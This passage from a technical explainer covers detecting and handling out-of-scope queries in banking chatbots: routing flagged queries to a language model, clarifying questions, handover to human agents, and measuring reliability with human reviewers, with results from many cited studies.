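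## Passing flagged queries to a larger language model

The larger language model reads the flagged query along with descriptions of the labels, then picks a label or rejects the query as out-of-scope. Zaera and colleagues built a version called UDRIL around the production classifier of the company Telepathy Labs.

### How UDRIL handles a query

1. DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, gives each intent a probability.
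2. NNK-Means, which measures how poorly a few stored centres reconstruct the query's representation, gives the query an unfamiliarity score.
3. If the score does not exceed the threshold, the assistant acts on DistilBERT's top intent.
4. If it does, Llama 3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, receives the query and descriptions of DistilBERT's three most probable intents. It chooses one of the three or answers "out-of-scope".

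For the joint-account request, the three intents might be "check balance", "transfer money" and "pay bill". Llama can detect that none of the intent descriptions mentions opening an account, while DistilBERT can use only the patterns it learned from its training queries.

Llama must be trained to reject queries, but the operator may have no out-of-scope examples. Zaera and colleagues make them from in-scope data by leaving the correct intent off the list of candidates. Each training query appears twice. The first copy comes with DistilBERT's top three intents, and the correct output is the query's true intent. The second comes with three intents drawn at random from all the others, and the correct output is "out-of-scope". For example, "How much is in my checking account" is a balance request, so Llama should reject it if the list contains only "pay bill", "transfer money" and "report lost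 card". They fine-tuned Llama on five queries per intent using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

These training examples are probably easier than the queries Llama receives in deployment. Three intents chosen at random from several dozen will usually have little to do with the query, but in deployment the list contains the three most similar to it. Taking the incorrect intents from DistilBERT's top-ranked predictions would make training more like the real task.

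### Results on four chatbots

Three of the test sets come from HINT3, a public collection of real messages to live chatbots released in 2020. Curekart sells fitness supplements, SOFMattress sells mattresses and Powerplay11 offers online gaming. Their training sets cover 21 to 57 intents, and their test sets contain many out-of-scope messages (about 68% of the Powerplay11 test set). The fourth set is private and holds 6,492 real utterances from users of Telepathy Labs' system. The researchers labelled these utterances by hand with 42 intents.

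The table gives F1, in percent, with the fine-tuned Llama.

| Queries sent to Llama | Curekart | SOFMattress | Powerplay11 | Average of the three | Private set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few (threshold 0.15) | 72.7 | 76.4 | 67.7 | 72.2 | 85.2 |
| More (0.10) | 77.9 | 77.7 | 70.1 | 75.2 | 85.7 |
| Many (0.05) | 79.1 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 76.1 | 85.3 |
| All | 78.7 | 77.7 | 70.8 | 75.7 | 85.0 |

Sending every query to Llama was no more accurate than sending many of them. The 0.4-point difference is too small to show that DistilBERT improves accuracy, but at the lowest threshold DistilBERT didn't reduce it either.

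Zaera and colleagues compare these averages with results for two larger models working alone. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) reports 74.5% for Claude 3 Haiku and 73.8% for Mistral Large. Zaera and colleagues report that UDRIL keeps its advantage however many queries it routes, but at the highest threshold it scores 72.2%, lower than both models. Its 76.1% is the best result from three thresholds on the test data, so an operator who chooses a threshold in advance should expect a slightly lower score.

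Fine-tuning mattered more than the threshold. Without it, the average on the public datasets never exceeded 62.8%, and F1 on the private set fell from 83.1% to 74.8% as Llama handled more queries. When all private queries went to Llama, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and in-scope accuracy from 76.8% to 85.6%. Out-of-scope precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of the queries Llama rejected were in scope. Fine-tuning lowered in-scope accuracy on all three public datasets, slightly on Curekart, from 80.6% to 74.3% on SOFMattress, and from 59.9% to 54.7% on Powerplay11.

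### The ceiling on recall

The language model can reject only the queries that reach it. Therefore

overall out-of-scope recall = share of out-of-scope queries flagged × share of those that the model rejects

If the threshold flags 70 of 100 out-of-scope queries and the larger model rejects 80% of those 70, the system catches 56. The classifier has already labeled the 30 unflagged queries, so even a perfect larger model could not raise recall above 70%.

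Depending on the threshold, UDRIL routed 70% to 96% of out-of-scope queries to Llama on Curekart, 84% to 98% on SOFMattress and 79% to 98% on Powerplay11. With the lowest threshold, which routed the most queries, its overall recall was 74.4%, 84.0% and 74.8%. Dividing these figures by the upper end of each range implies that Llama rejected about 78%, 86% and 76% of the out-of-scope queries it received. At this threshold on Curekart, about 4 of every 100 out-of-scope queries never reached Llama and Llama gave another 22 a label, so an even lower threshold would have helped little. With the highest threshold, 30 of every 100 never reached Llama.

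An in-scope query that DistilBERT mislabels can be corrected only if the right intent is also among the top three. A high top-three rate can exaggerate how many of these errors are correctable. Suppose the classifier's first choice is right for 85 of 100 in-scope queries and the right intent is in its top three for 95. Only 10 of the 15 mislabelled queries can then be corrected. If the threshold flags 80% of those 10 and the larger model picks the right intent for 90% of the flagged queries, the system corrects about 7 of the 15. When the right intent is not in the top three, the best outcome is a rejection, which UDRIL's training encourages.

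Passing flagged queries to a larger model can also raise precision, because the system rejects a query only if both the score and the model mark it as out of scope. In the earlier example with 5% prevalence, the bank's threshold flags 400 out-of-scope queries and 475 in-scope ones. If the model rejects 80% of the flagged out-of-scope queries and 20% of the flagged in-scope ones, the system rejects 320 and 95 respectively. Precision rises from 46% to 77%, but recall falls from 80% to 64%.

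### The earlier design

Arora, Jain and Merugu combined a small classifier with a large model a year before UDRIL. Their first stage was a sentence-embedding model fine-tuned on each chatbot's examples. They ran it multiple times with Monte Carlo dropout and called the large model if the predicted label varied between passes. They tested the design on the three HINT3 datasets and three of their own from online shopping. The table shows the version with 20 passes and Claude 3 Haiku as the large model.

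| | F1, five datasets | F1, all six | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 69.8% | 65.8% | 0.03 s |
| Both | 74.0% | 69.7% | 1.29 s |
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 76.0% | 73.6% | 2.35 s |

They summarise this as performing within about 2% of the large model at roughly half its latency. That is true of five datasets, but including the sixth doubles the gap to about 4 points. The sixth contains questions from a shopping forum, while the classifier was trained on messages to a shopping assistant. Performance drops more for small classifiers than for large models when the source of the text changes, and passing uncertain queries to the large model doesn't fully make up for it.

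The 20 dropout passes take 0.03 seconds each, or 0.6 seconds in total, which is almost half of the combined system's latency. Arora, Jain and Merugu note that running the passes as one batch would shorten the total time. UDRIL computes its score from the single pass that the classifier already makes.

The two teams disagree about fine-tuning the large model. Arora, Jain and Merugu consider it impractical for a company that hosts hundreds of chatbots, because each would need its own copy of the model. Zaera and colleagues reply that the model learns to apply written descriptions of intents, and that these descriptions can change later. A Llama fine-tuned with Curekart's descriptions did about as well on the other two HINT3 datasets as one fine-tuned with those datasets' own descriptions. This is encouraging, although all three datasets come from consumer chatbots. The reply also applies only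 to the second stage, where the large model is used. If the bank adds an intent for opening accounts, that intent can't appear in DistilBERT's top three until someone retrains DistilBERT.

### When the larger model overrules the flags

The ceiling had a large effect when Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) studied conversations among three or more people in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*. They fine-tuned BERT five times on ten examples per intent and passed an utterance to a larger model when the five copies' probabilities differed enough.

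One of their two test sets came from visitors talking to a receptionist robot in a hospital, with eight intents. The published scores imply 160 test utterances, 27 of them out-of-scope, and the following counts:

| | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope caught | In-scope wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rejecting everything it flags | 50.4% | 23 of 27 | 63 of 133 |
| BERT, then a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 | 91.7% | 9 of 27 | 4 of 133 |

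Passing flagged queries to DeepSeek-R1 cut out-of-scope recall from 85% to 33%, because the model rejected only 9 of the 23 out-of-scope utterances it received (85% × 39% = 33%). Out-of-scope F1 rose from 40.7% to 45.0% only because false rejections fell even more. This may be a good trade for a robot that gives directions, but an assistant that moves money might need the higher recall.

On the other test set, which covers 30 intents in dialogue from television shows, out-of-scope F1 fell from 49.4% to 29.5%. The task is also hard for people, who reached only 62.8% after seeing ten examples per intent.

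Castillo-López and colleagues also shortened the list of labels, as UDRIL does, but let its length vary. They gave the larger model the smallest set of intents whose BERT probabilities added up to at least 85%. This removed about 80% of the intents for the television dialogue and half of those for the hospital. The right intent was on the list slightly more than 90% of the time, so the larger model could not choose it for nearly one in ten in-scope utterances. In the hospital test, DeepSeek-R1 caught 9 out-of-scope utterances with the shorter list and 6 with the full one, which is too few to prove much. BERT flagged 86 of the 160 utterances, so average latency was still 55% to 57% of what it would have been with the larger model alone.

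### Language models as judges of scope

Language models differ widely in how many out-of-scope queries they reject. Arora, Jain and Merugu tested seven models in 2024 and found that average recall ranged from 25% for Claude Instant to 64% for Mistral Large.

They ran a controlled experiment to find out why recall was so low. Starting from 20 narrow intents about shopping for laptops, they merged some into broader ones and varied how many the model had to choose from. Detection got worse as labels became broader or more numerous, much more so for the language models than for the small classifier. In-scope accuracy hardly changed when labels became broader. A bank's model could therefore label supported requests well but still accept the request for a joint account, because an intent called "account services" seems to cover it.

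Newer models differ just as widely. Rafe and Das added an explicit "out of scope" option to the 150 intents of CLINC150 and counted how often each model chose it for 200 out-of-scope queries.

| Model | Out-of-scope queries rejected |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning before it answers | 66.5% |
| Jev | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B | at most 30% |

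Reasoning did not help Qwen3.6-27B here. Jev wrongly chose the out-of-scope option for only 0.3% of in-scope queries. Rafe and Das cite another 2026 evaluation of Jev on CLINC150, in which it rejected 77.6% of out-of-scope queries, and suggest that the wording of the option may explain part of the difference.

Two other studies found similar gaps. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested open models on documents that fitted none of 16 categories, with "none of the above" as an option. Depending on the prompt, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B rejected 37% to 64% of the documents, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected 3% to 20%. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave models a narrow job and measured whether they stuck to it. On average, they accepted about 92% of in-scope requests but refused only about 64% of out-of-scope ones. Across two kinds of out-of-scope request, Claude Opus 4.1 refused about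 95% and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku about 43%.

An operator can't assume that a capable model can identify out-of-scope queries reliably. Testing it on a few hundred labelled queries would show how often it rejects out-of-scope requests and how often it rejects supported ones. The document study measured only the first rate, and a model that rejected everything would score 100% on it.

If the larger model accepts too many out-of-scope queries, the operator can also use a score to reject queries. Rafe and Das combined an explicit option to reject with a threshold on Qwen3.6-27B's probabilities, set to keep errors among accepted in-scope queries near 5%. The combination accepted 3.5% of out-of-scope queries, compared with 16.5% for the threshold alone. Arora, Jain and Merugu had Mistral-7B choose an intent without an option to reject. They then compared its internal representation of the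 query with those of the chosen intent's training examples, and rejected the query if the average cosine similarity was low.

| Mistral-7B | Out-of-scope recall, before and after | In-scope accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 46.5% → 71.5% | 84.2% → 76.7% |
| Curekart | 37.6% → 78.2% | 86.3% → 73.6% |
| Powerplay11 | 20.5% → 95.0% | 68.9% → 41.1% |

The method added about 0.3 seconds per query. Overall F1 rose on all three datasets, but on Powerplay11 the system mishandled 59% of supported requests, and a chatbot with that error rate would be of little use. A more lenient threshold would restore some of the in-scope accuracy.

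### Deferring to a model that is weaker overall

The second stage doesn't have to be the better model. Rafe and Das prove a simple identity for the accuracy of such a system:

accuracy = A₁ + e × Δ

A₁ is the first stage's accuracy, e is the share of queries it passes on, and Δ is how much more accurate the second stage is than the first on those queries. The second stage's accuracy on the other queries does not affect the system's overall accuracy.

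In *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026), BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical language, detected sentences describing drug side effects with an F1 of 91.1%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-5-nano. Passing 7% of sentences to GPT-5-nano still raised F1 to 92.8%. BioBERT missed hedged statements, such as discomfort that "may be related" to a medicine, and GPT-5-nano caught more of them but raised more false alarms. Accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8%. Since only 7% of sentences were passed on, GPT-5-nano must have been about 14 points more accurate than BioBERT on those sentences.

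A logistic regression selected which sentences to pass on. It was trained to predict BioBERT's mistakes from BioBERT's probabilities and features of the text, such as length and the presence of causal words. Entropy was the strongest predictor. BioBERT itself was unchanged. On a second task, classifying the outcomes of treatments, GPT-5-nano outperformed BioBERT (96.7% against 88.7%), and passing on 16.8% of cases raised F1 to 98.0%.

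These gains are based on few cases. On the first test's 500 sentences, the learned rule got about five more right than BioBERT alone and about two more than a plain confidence threshold, which sent only 2.2% of them to the larger model. Two language models labelled the second test, and the researchers kept only the cases where both labels matched, which probably favours another language model. Neither task has an out-of-scope class, so the study supports passing on likely mistakes but not passing on novel queries. The rule also sent GPT-5-nano some sentences that had already been classified correctly, and GPT-5-nano got them wrong.

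### Whether the first stage is still needed

Language models are now cheap enough that an operator might send them every query. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares a fine-tuned RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given only the list of labels.

| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ATIS (flight enquiries) | 95.9% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy on CLINC150, all queries | 89.1% | 88.5% |
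| CLINC150, in-scope accuracy | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| CLINC150, out-of-scope recall | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Median latency | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |
| Price per 1,000 queries | none beyond hardware | $0.25 |

The reported tie between RoBERTa and Haiku on CLINC150 depends on the share of queries that are out-of-scope, which was 18% in the test set. At the reported accuracies, a bank with 10,000 queries a day, 5% of them out-of-scope, would see about 590 mistakes a day from RoBERTa and 1,100 from Haiku. Haiku makes fewer mistakes only when more than about 20% of queries are out-of-scope. However, about a third of Haiku's errors on in-scope queries were rejections rather than wrong actions.

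Other 2026 results also favour trained classifiers on in-scope queries. Rafe and Das found that DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on Banking77, chose the right one of 77 banking intents 95.0% of the time, while the best general language model, given no examples, reached 82.5%. The gap was much smaller on CLINC150, where DeBERTa scored 95.3% and Gemma-4-31B scored 94.2%. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT-family models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews, news and encyclopedia entries. The BERT-family models were about as accurate or better, and their cost and latency were one to two orders of magnitude lower.

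Cost is a weak reason for the bank to keep its classifier, however. Sending all 10,000 queries to Haiku would cost $2.50 a day, or about $900 a year. Cost matters more to a company with 10 million queries a day, which would pay $2,500 a day. Rafe and Das used a 2-billion-parameter first stage that passed 30% of in-scope CLINC150 queries to Gemma-4-31B, and their system matched Gemma's accuracy at 37% of its cost. The system could not reject queries, so it gave every out-of-scope request a label.

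Speed is a better reason to pass on only the flagged queries. If the bank escalates 8.75% of its queries, average latency with Haiku as the second stage is about 88 milliseconds, and more than nine in ten customers don't wait for Haiku. Sakalkar, Singh and Raskar (2026) give further reasons in *KumbhDoot*, their design for an assistant at the Kumbh Mela, a religious gathering of tens of millions of people in India. Phones there often lose their connection, a report of a lost child can't wait for a slow reply, and a false answer about medical help could be dangerous. Their system therefore matches each query to about 520 labelled examples and calls a language model only when stored answers don't suffice. They have not yet evaluated it in a controlled test.

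Replacing the classifier with a language model makes the most sense when the labels keep changing. Rodrigues and Vas split the CLINC150 intents into two halves to simulate two different apps. A RoBERTa trained on the first half scored 96.8% on that half and 0% on the second, because it can't output a label it never learned. Haiku, given the list of intents for each half, scored about 94% on both. An operator who launches a new assistant without labelled queries could start with a language model alone and train a classifier after collecting enough real queries.

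A bank with stable intents and plenty of labelled data can use a classifier to label supported requests and a language model to reject out-of-scope ones, provided the threshold is set to flag queries readily. RoBERTa's 58.1% recall came from an extra label, not a post-hoc score. The best score from Gulati and colleagues flagged 8.6% of in-scope queries when it caught 95% of out-of-scope ones. With that score, the bank would send about 1,300 of its 10,000 queries to the language model if 5% of them were out of scope. If Haiku rejected 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries it received, overall recall would be about 81%, close to what Haiku achieves alone, and the classifier would still label most supported requests. Near out-of-scope queries would lower recall because the score would flag fewer of them.

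## Clarifying questions and handover to a human agent

An assistant can also handle a flagged query by asking the customer about it or by passing the conversation to a person. Most platforms combine the two and start with questions, which cost the operator less. But questions take the customer's time, and for some kinds of query they don't help.

### A typical fallback sequence

Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff* sets out a two-stage procedure for messages with low confidence:

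1. The assistant names its best guess and asks the customer to confirm it.
2. If the customer says no, the assistant asks for a different wording.
3. If the new wording also gets low confidence, the assistant asks the customer to confirm a new guess.
4. If the customer says no again, the assistant runs a final action, such as a handover.

If the customer confirms a guess, or the classifier has high confidence in its prediction for the new wording, the conversation continues as normal. The piggy-bank query would probably end at step 1, when the customer says yes to "check balance". The customer who wants a joint account has to reject one wrong guess, rephrase, and then reject another. Even then, the default final action only sends a stock message and resets the conversation, so developers have to add the handover themselves.

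Microsoft's *Design graceful fallbacks and handoffs* recommends at most two fallback questions per session, one fewer than Rasa's sequence allows. According to Microsoft, the default in Copilot Studio, its tool for building chatbots, is to ask the customer to rephrase no more than twice and then start an escalation. The limit of two is a judgement about how often people will tolerate repeating themselves, and Microsoft gives no data for it.

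### Matching the response to the cause

A fixed sequence treats all flagged queries alike, but the useful response depends on why the query was hard.

| Cause | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels fit | "move 200 to my credit card" | a choice between the two |
| Unusual wording | "yo whats left in the piggy bank til payday" | confirm the best guess, or ask for another wording |
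| No label fits | "can I open a joint account with my sister" | say what the assistant covers, and offer a person |
| A mistake would be costly | "my purse got stolen, is my money still there" | immediate handover |

Platforms use simple rules to decide when to offer customers a choice of intents. Genesys' *Intent Disambiguation* describes listing the intents whose confidence is within 50% of the top one and showing the customer the best three. AWS documents a tool for Amazon Lex that offers a choice when several intents have similar scores, or when the top score is low but other candidates are viable. In its example of low confidence, tracking baggage scores 0.25, changing a flight 0.23 and cancelling a flight 0.19, and the customer sees all three.

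We would also expect low, even scores when no intent fits, so this rule could offer three wrong choices to someone with an unsupported request. A distance score can help the bank decide when to ask a question. It could ask when the probabilities are split and the distance is ordinary, and not ask when the distance is large. Some near out-of-scope queries would still get a list of choices, so each list needs a "none of these" option that leads to a person.

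Amazon Lex also has a version that uses a language model to check whether a message fits more than one intent, based on the intents' names and descriptions, according to AWS's *Resolve ambiguous user inputs with Intent Disambiguation*. AWS's *IntentDisambiguationSettings* lists it as off by default.

Asking a customer to rephrase an unsupported request is a poor response, because the assistant can't fulfil the request however it is worded. The new wording may also look more like a known intent. If the customer tries "put my sister on my account so we can both move money", the assistant may start a transfer. Microsoft advises saying plainly that the assistant can't help and suggesting things it can do. For unsupported requests that developers expect, Rasa suggests a separate intent with its own reply. In its example, the bot acknowledges a job seeker's request but says it can't handle it "yet".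 Microsoft warns against saying "yet" unless the company has concrete plans to add the feature.

To get its platform to return no intent, Uniphore recommends that developers create three out-of-scope intents and train them all on the same list of 20 to 100 common words. If a message matches the three equally, none of them can get more than a third of the total confidence, which is well below the platform's default threshold. The method probably works better on vague messages than on the joint-account request, which shares more words with the bank's real intents than with a list of common words.

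The bot should skip clarifying questions when a message is urgent. To show the value of a list of choices, LivePerson's *What's disambiguation?* gives the example of a customer who accidentally sends "I lost my", which could concern a lost card or a death in the family. A list is fine for a lost card if one of the choices blocks the card immediately, but a bereaved customer should probably not have to pick the subject from a menu. As the stolen-purse example showed, a handover can be worthwhile even when the classifier is confident, so the bank could hand over any message for which an urgent label has more than a small probability. Frustration is another good reason to stop asking questions. In an example from NICE's *Set Up NLU and Action Fallback*, a customer writes "It's not working!!!" and the bot offers a transfer to a human.

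### Conformal clarification

The rules for offering a choice use cut-offs such as 50%, with no indication of how often the right intent will be on the list. den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, choose the cut-off so that the list contains the right intent at a chosen rate. Two of the researchers worked at the Dutch bank ING. Their method leaves the classifier unchanged and works as follows for a target of 95%:

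1. Take held-out in-scope queries, say 199, and for each one compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label.
2. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one in position (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190. Call it q.
3. For a new query, list every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If the list has one label, act on it. If it has two to seven, ask the customer to choose. If it has more than seven, ask for another wording or hand over.

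The same counting argument as for conformal p-values shows that the list contains the right label at least 95% of the time, on average over in-scope queries from the same source.

Suppose q is 0.85, so a label needs a probability of at least 15%. In the earlier three-intent example, the classifier assigns 99.1% to "pay bill" for the electricity bill request, so the assistant acts. For the credit-card request, it assigns 52% and 47% to two labels, so the assistant asks the user to clarify. But it also assigns 99.1% to "pay bill" for the jazz request, so the assistant treats that as a bill payment. The method misses this error because it relies on softmax probabilities, which can be high for out-of-scope requests.

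With many labels, it's also possible that none reaches 15%. The published algorithm does not handle an empty list separately, so it would ask a question with no choices. An operator should hand these queries to a human agent instead.

den Hengst and colleagues tested the method on six public datasets and about 20,000 Dutch banking queries with 61 intents. They set the target separately for each dataset. All the classifiers were BERT models or similar.

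| Dataset | Target | Right label on the list | One label, no question | Choices per question | Rejected as too ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTOD | 99% | 99% | 100% | none asked | 0% |
| ATIS (flights) | 99% | 99% | 98% | 2.5 | 0% |
| CLINC150, in-scope | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.7 | 0% |
| ACID (insurance) | 98% | 98% | 87% | 3.0 | 3% |
| HWU64 | 95% | 95% | 82% | 2.8 | 1% |
| Banking77 | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.8 | 4% |
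| Dutch banking | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |

On most public datasets, the assistant would rarely need to ask a clarifying question. On the real banking queries, it would have to ask one of about two thirds of customers, even with the lowest target in the table. This result is the most relevant to a bank and the least encouraging. A fixed list of the five most probable intents also included the right one 91% of the time on the Dutch data, without rejecting any queries. The conformal method's advantage on that data is that a quarter of customers get no question and the others see shorter lists.

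The method also worked with confidence scores from a commercial service, Dialogflow CX. On Banking77, with a target of 90%, the list contained the right label 91% of the time, and 66% of queries needed no clarifying question.

The conformal method detected out-of-scope queries poorly at these settings. When den Hengst and colleagues counted a rejection as an out-of-scope flag, F1 on CLINC150 was only 7%. A rejection requires at least eight labels above the cut-off, and the classifier seldom spreads its probability that widely on an out-of-scope query. The ranking was still reasonable, with an AUROC of 88%. After they tuned the target and the maximum list length on data that included out-of-scope queries, F1 rose to 91%. On Banking77 it rose from 76% to 90%, although the out-of-scope queries there were about flights, which made them easy to recognise. The tuned settings would make the assistant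 ask more questions, with longer lists. The bank would therefore do better to use a separate unfamiliarity score first and keep the conformal list for queries that look familiar.

With 61 intents, there are nearly 500 million possible lists of two to seven intents. That is too many to write questions for by hand, so den Hengst and colleagues have a language model write each question from the list and the customer's message. They did not evaluate these questions thoroughly, and their method has no rule for when to stop asking. Microsoft's limit of two questions would be a sensible addition.

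### What the human agent needs

A good handover lets the customer continue from where they left off. Microsoft says Copilot Studio can give the agent the full conversation history and all relevant variables. For customer-service software without a ready-made connection, Microsoft's *Configure handoff to any generic engagement hub* tells developers to build an adapter that relays messages in both directions. ServiceNow's *Live agent chat context variables* (2026) describes using variables to route the conversation as well as to inform the agent, so the bank could send a customer reporting a stolen card straight to its fraud team.

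The classifier's label is of limited use to the agent. Ada's *Topic and Intent classification at handoff* explains how to pass on the detected intent, but notes that it may be missing because the system has little time to classify the conversation. The intent also isn't updated if the customer later changes the subject. The label is especially likely to be wrong for a flagged query, and an agent who sees "transfer money" next to the joint-account request may start with the wrong question. It would be safer to show the two or three candidates, the reason for the flag, the customer's original words and any choices the customer rejected.

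Rasa recommends removing the fallback exchange from the conversation state afterwards, so that it doesn't distort later predictions. Its sample code passes the conversation to customer service before this reset. Developers who change that order could lose the record of what the assistant has already tried.

### Access to a person

In its 2023 report *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described bank customers caught in "doom loops", unable to get an answer or reach a human. It estimated that about 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The bureau warned that a chatbot may fail to recognise when a customer is invoking a legal right. Disputing a payment is one example. If the chatbot has no label for disputes and classifies one as a balance request, the missed out-of-scope query could become a legal problem. The report did not create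 a right to a human agent.

From June 2026, EU Directive 2023/2673 gives consumers buying financial services at a distance the right to request a human when using a trader's online tools, such as a chatbot. They can do this before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The joint-account request would normally come before a contract, so a European bank could not rely on an automatic "I can't help with that" reply.

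The right to reach a person is of little use to a customer if nobody is available. Waits can be long even when there are just enough agents for the workload, as in the earlier staffing example. The assistant should tell the customer the expected wait and offer a callback. Outside working hours it can take a message, but urgent requests, such as blocking a card, need an automatic route or a night shift. The assistant should not send the customer back to the start of the fallback sequence, because that would recreate the loop.

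### Testing the people as well as the classifier

Human agents also make mistakes, so the accuracy of the classifier does not settle how well the whole arrangement works. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure the reliability of an AI system together with its reviewers:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people resolve correctly.

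In the earlier comparison of two scores, the bank's Score A accepted 9,125 of 10,000 queries, got 8,375 of them right, and sent the other 875 to staff. Reliability is therefore 83.75% + 8.75% × h, where h is the share of those 875 queries that staff resolve. Reliability is 91.6% if staff resolve 90% of them and 89.0% if they resolve 60%. Staff must resolve at least about 71% for reliability to reach 90%, and the bank can check before launch whether they do.

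Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audit cases, such as deciding whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system output its confidence, and the researchers counted cases below a threshold as sent to a clinician. They chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence range reached the target, which was 76%.

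GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases to qualify, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five different values, which left so few possible thresholds that it qualified only if every case was reviewed.

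Chatrath and colleagues tested many targets. When they aimed exactly at the target, only 46% of thresholds qualified. Aiming 5 points higher as a safety margin raised that to 95%.

No clinicians reviewed the cases, however. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and the results depend heavily on this number:

| Assumed success of reviewers | Average share of cases under review |
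|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 100% | 38.9% |

At 80%, most of the selected thresholds sent every case to review. Systems also differed in their break-even success rate, which is how often reviewers must be right for the system to qualify. It was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna.

Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the cases that reach reviewers may also be harder than average. The bank can measure h directly by having a second agent check a random sample of escalated conversations. It should do this separately for each kind of request, since staff may handle lost cards well and unusual account questions badly.

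### Learning from the agents' answers

Each handover also provides an example of a query that was difficult for the classifier. Microsoft recommends tracking the messages that reach the fallback, both to find new training examples for existing topics and to identify where new topics are needed. Microsoft describes this as an offline exercise, so the assistant does not change while customers are using it.

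At the bank, the human agent could end each conversation by recording the right intent or marking the request as unsupported. The bank would then add the piggy-bank query to the training data for "check balance". Unsupported requests would go into a separate pool, where a clustering algorithm can group similar ones for someone to read. If the pool contains hundreds of requests for joint accounts, the bank can build that service into the assistant, add the intent and retrain the classifier. If there are only a few, a specific reply like those Rasa suggests may be enough.

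The separate pool matters for distance scores. If someone adds the joint-account request to the examples of "transfer money", similar requests will be close to a known example and the detector will accept them. Retraining also changes the representations, so the bank has to recompute the score's statistics and reset the threshold. It needs held-out queries from all traffic for this, because flagged queries alone are a biased sample.

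*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly such learning can reduce the need for people. Queries arrive one at a time as representations. For each one, the system either guesses the label and never finds out whether it was right, or asks an expert for the correct label and stores it. In the experiments, calling the expert carries a penalty of 2 relative to a correct guess, and a wrong guess carries a penalty of 11. The total of these penalties is called regret.

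Their most cautious method draws the smallest convex region around the stored queries of each label. It guesses only when a new query falls inside one of these regions and calls the expert otherwise. If the true region of every label is convex and the expert is always right, the method never makes a mistake. When representations consist of a single number, they prove that the average number of expert calls over T queries with N labels is at most

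2N log(T + 1)

With four labels and 10,000 queries, that is 74 calls. In the worst case, no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the stored queries enclose almost none of that space. In a simulation with 50 dimensions, the cautious method called the expert for all 5,000 queries. Réveillard and colleagues therefore propose a bolder version, which guesses when the distance to the nearest region is at most τ times the distance to the next nearest. If a query is 0.4 from "check balance" and 0.5 from "transfer money", the ratio is 0.8, so the system guesses when τ is 0.9 and calls the expert when τ is 0.7. They have not proved a guarantee for this version.

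They tested the system on 7,365 Quora questions, in 1,103 groups that could each share one answer. It started with one example from each group and handled the other 6,262. Each expert call added 2 to the total penalty and each mistake added 11, so calling the expert every time would have given a penalty of 12,524. With the best representations and τ at 0.9, the penalty was 836, compared with 2,442 for a method that always guessed the nearest cluster. Measuring the distance to the nearest stored question is much simpler to compute than using regions and did almost as well, with a penalty of 921.

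These savings are optimistic for a bank. Réveillard and colleagues report the best of several values of τ tried on the same data, and the experts in the experiment never made mistakes. Every group also had an example from the start, so no question came from a new group. The guessing rule is poorly suited to new requests because it uses only the ratio of the distances. A request at distances of 4 and 5 is treated the same as one at 0.4 and 0.5, although it is ten times as far from anything in the store. The bank would need to add a limit on the distance itself.

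The best τ also varied widely, from 0.9 on the Quora questions to 0.3 on posts from technical forums, where groups had only 1.34 questions on average. With so few examples per answer, asking the expert far more often worked better. An intent that the bank has just added also has few examples, so the assistant should keep sending doubtful cases of that intent to staff until it has collected more.

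## Failures after deployment

A false-flag rate measured on held-out queries becomes unreliable after deployment as the queries and the software that scores them change. Even without such changes, a good average can hide groups of customers for whom the detector works poorly, and some people will send queries designed to get past it or to overload the staff who handle flagged queries.

### Drift in what customers write

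Suppose the bank launches a savings account called Nest. "How much is in my nest" is a balance request, but no training query used the word that way, so its score will probably be high. Holidays, tax deadlines and new slang can have the same effect. Out-of-scope queries change too. If a popular app lets friends share bills, customers may start asking the bank's assistant to "split my bill with Sam". The assistant can't do this, but the request looks a lot like "pay bill".

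The escalation rate is the easiest number to watch. It depends on prevalence, the false-flag rate and out-of-scope recall, so it can stay the same when two of these move in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the bank gets 10,000 queries a day, 5% of them out-of-scope. The table shows what could happen after the changes above.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
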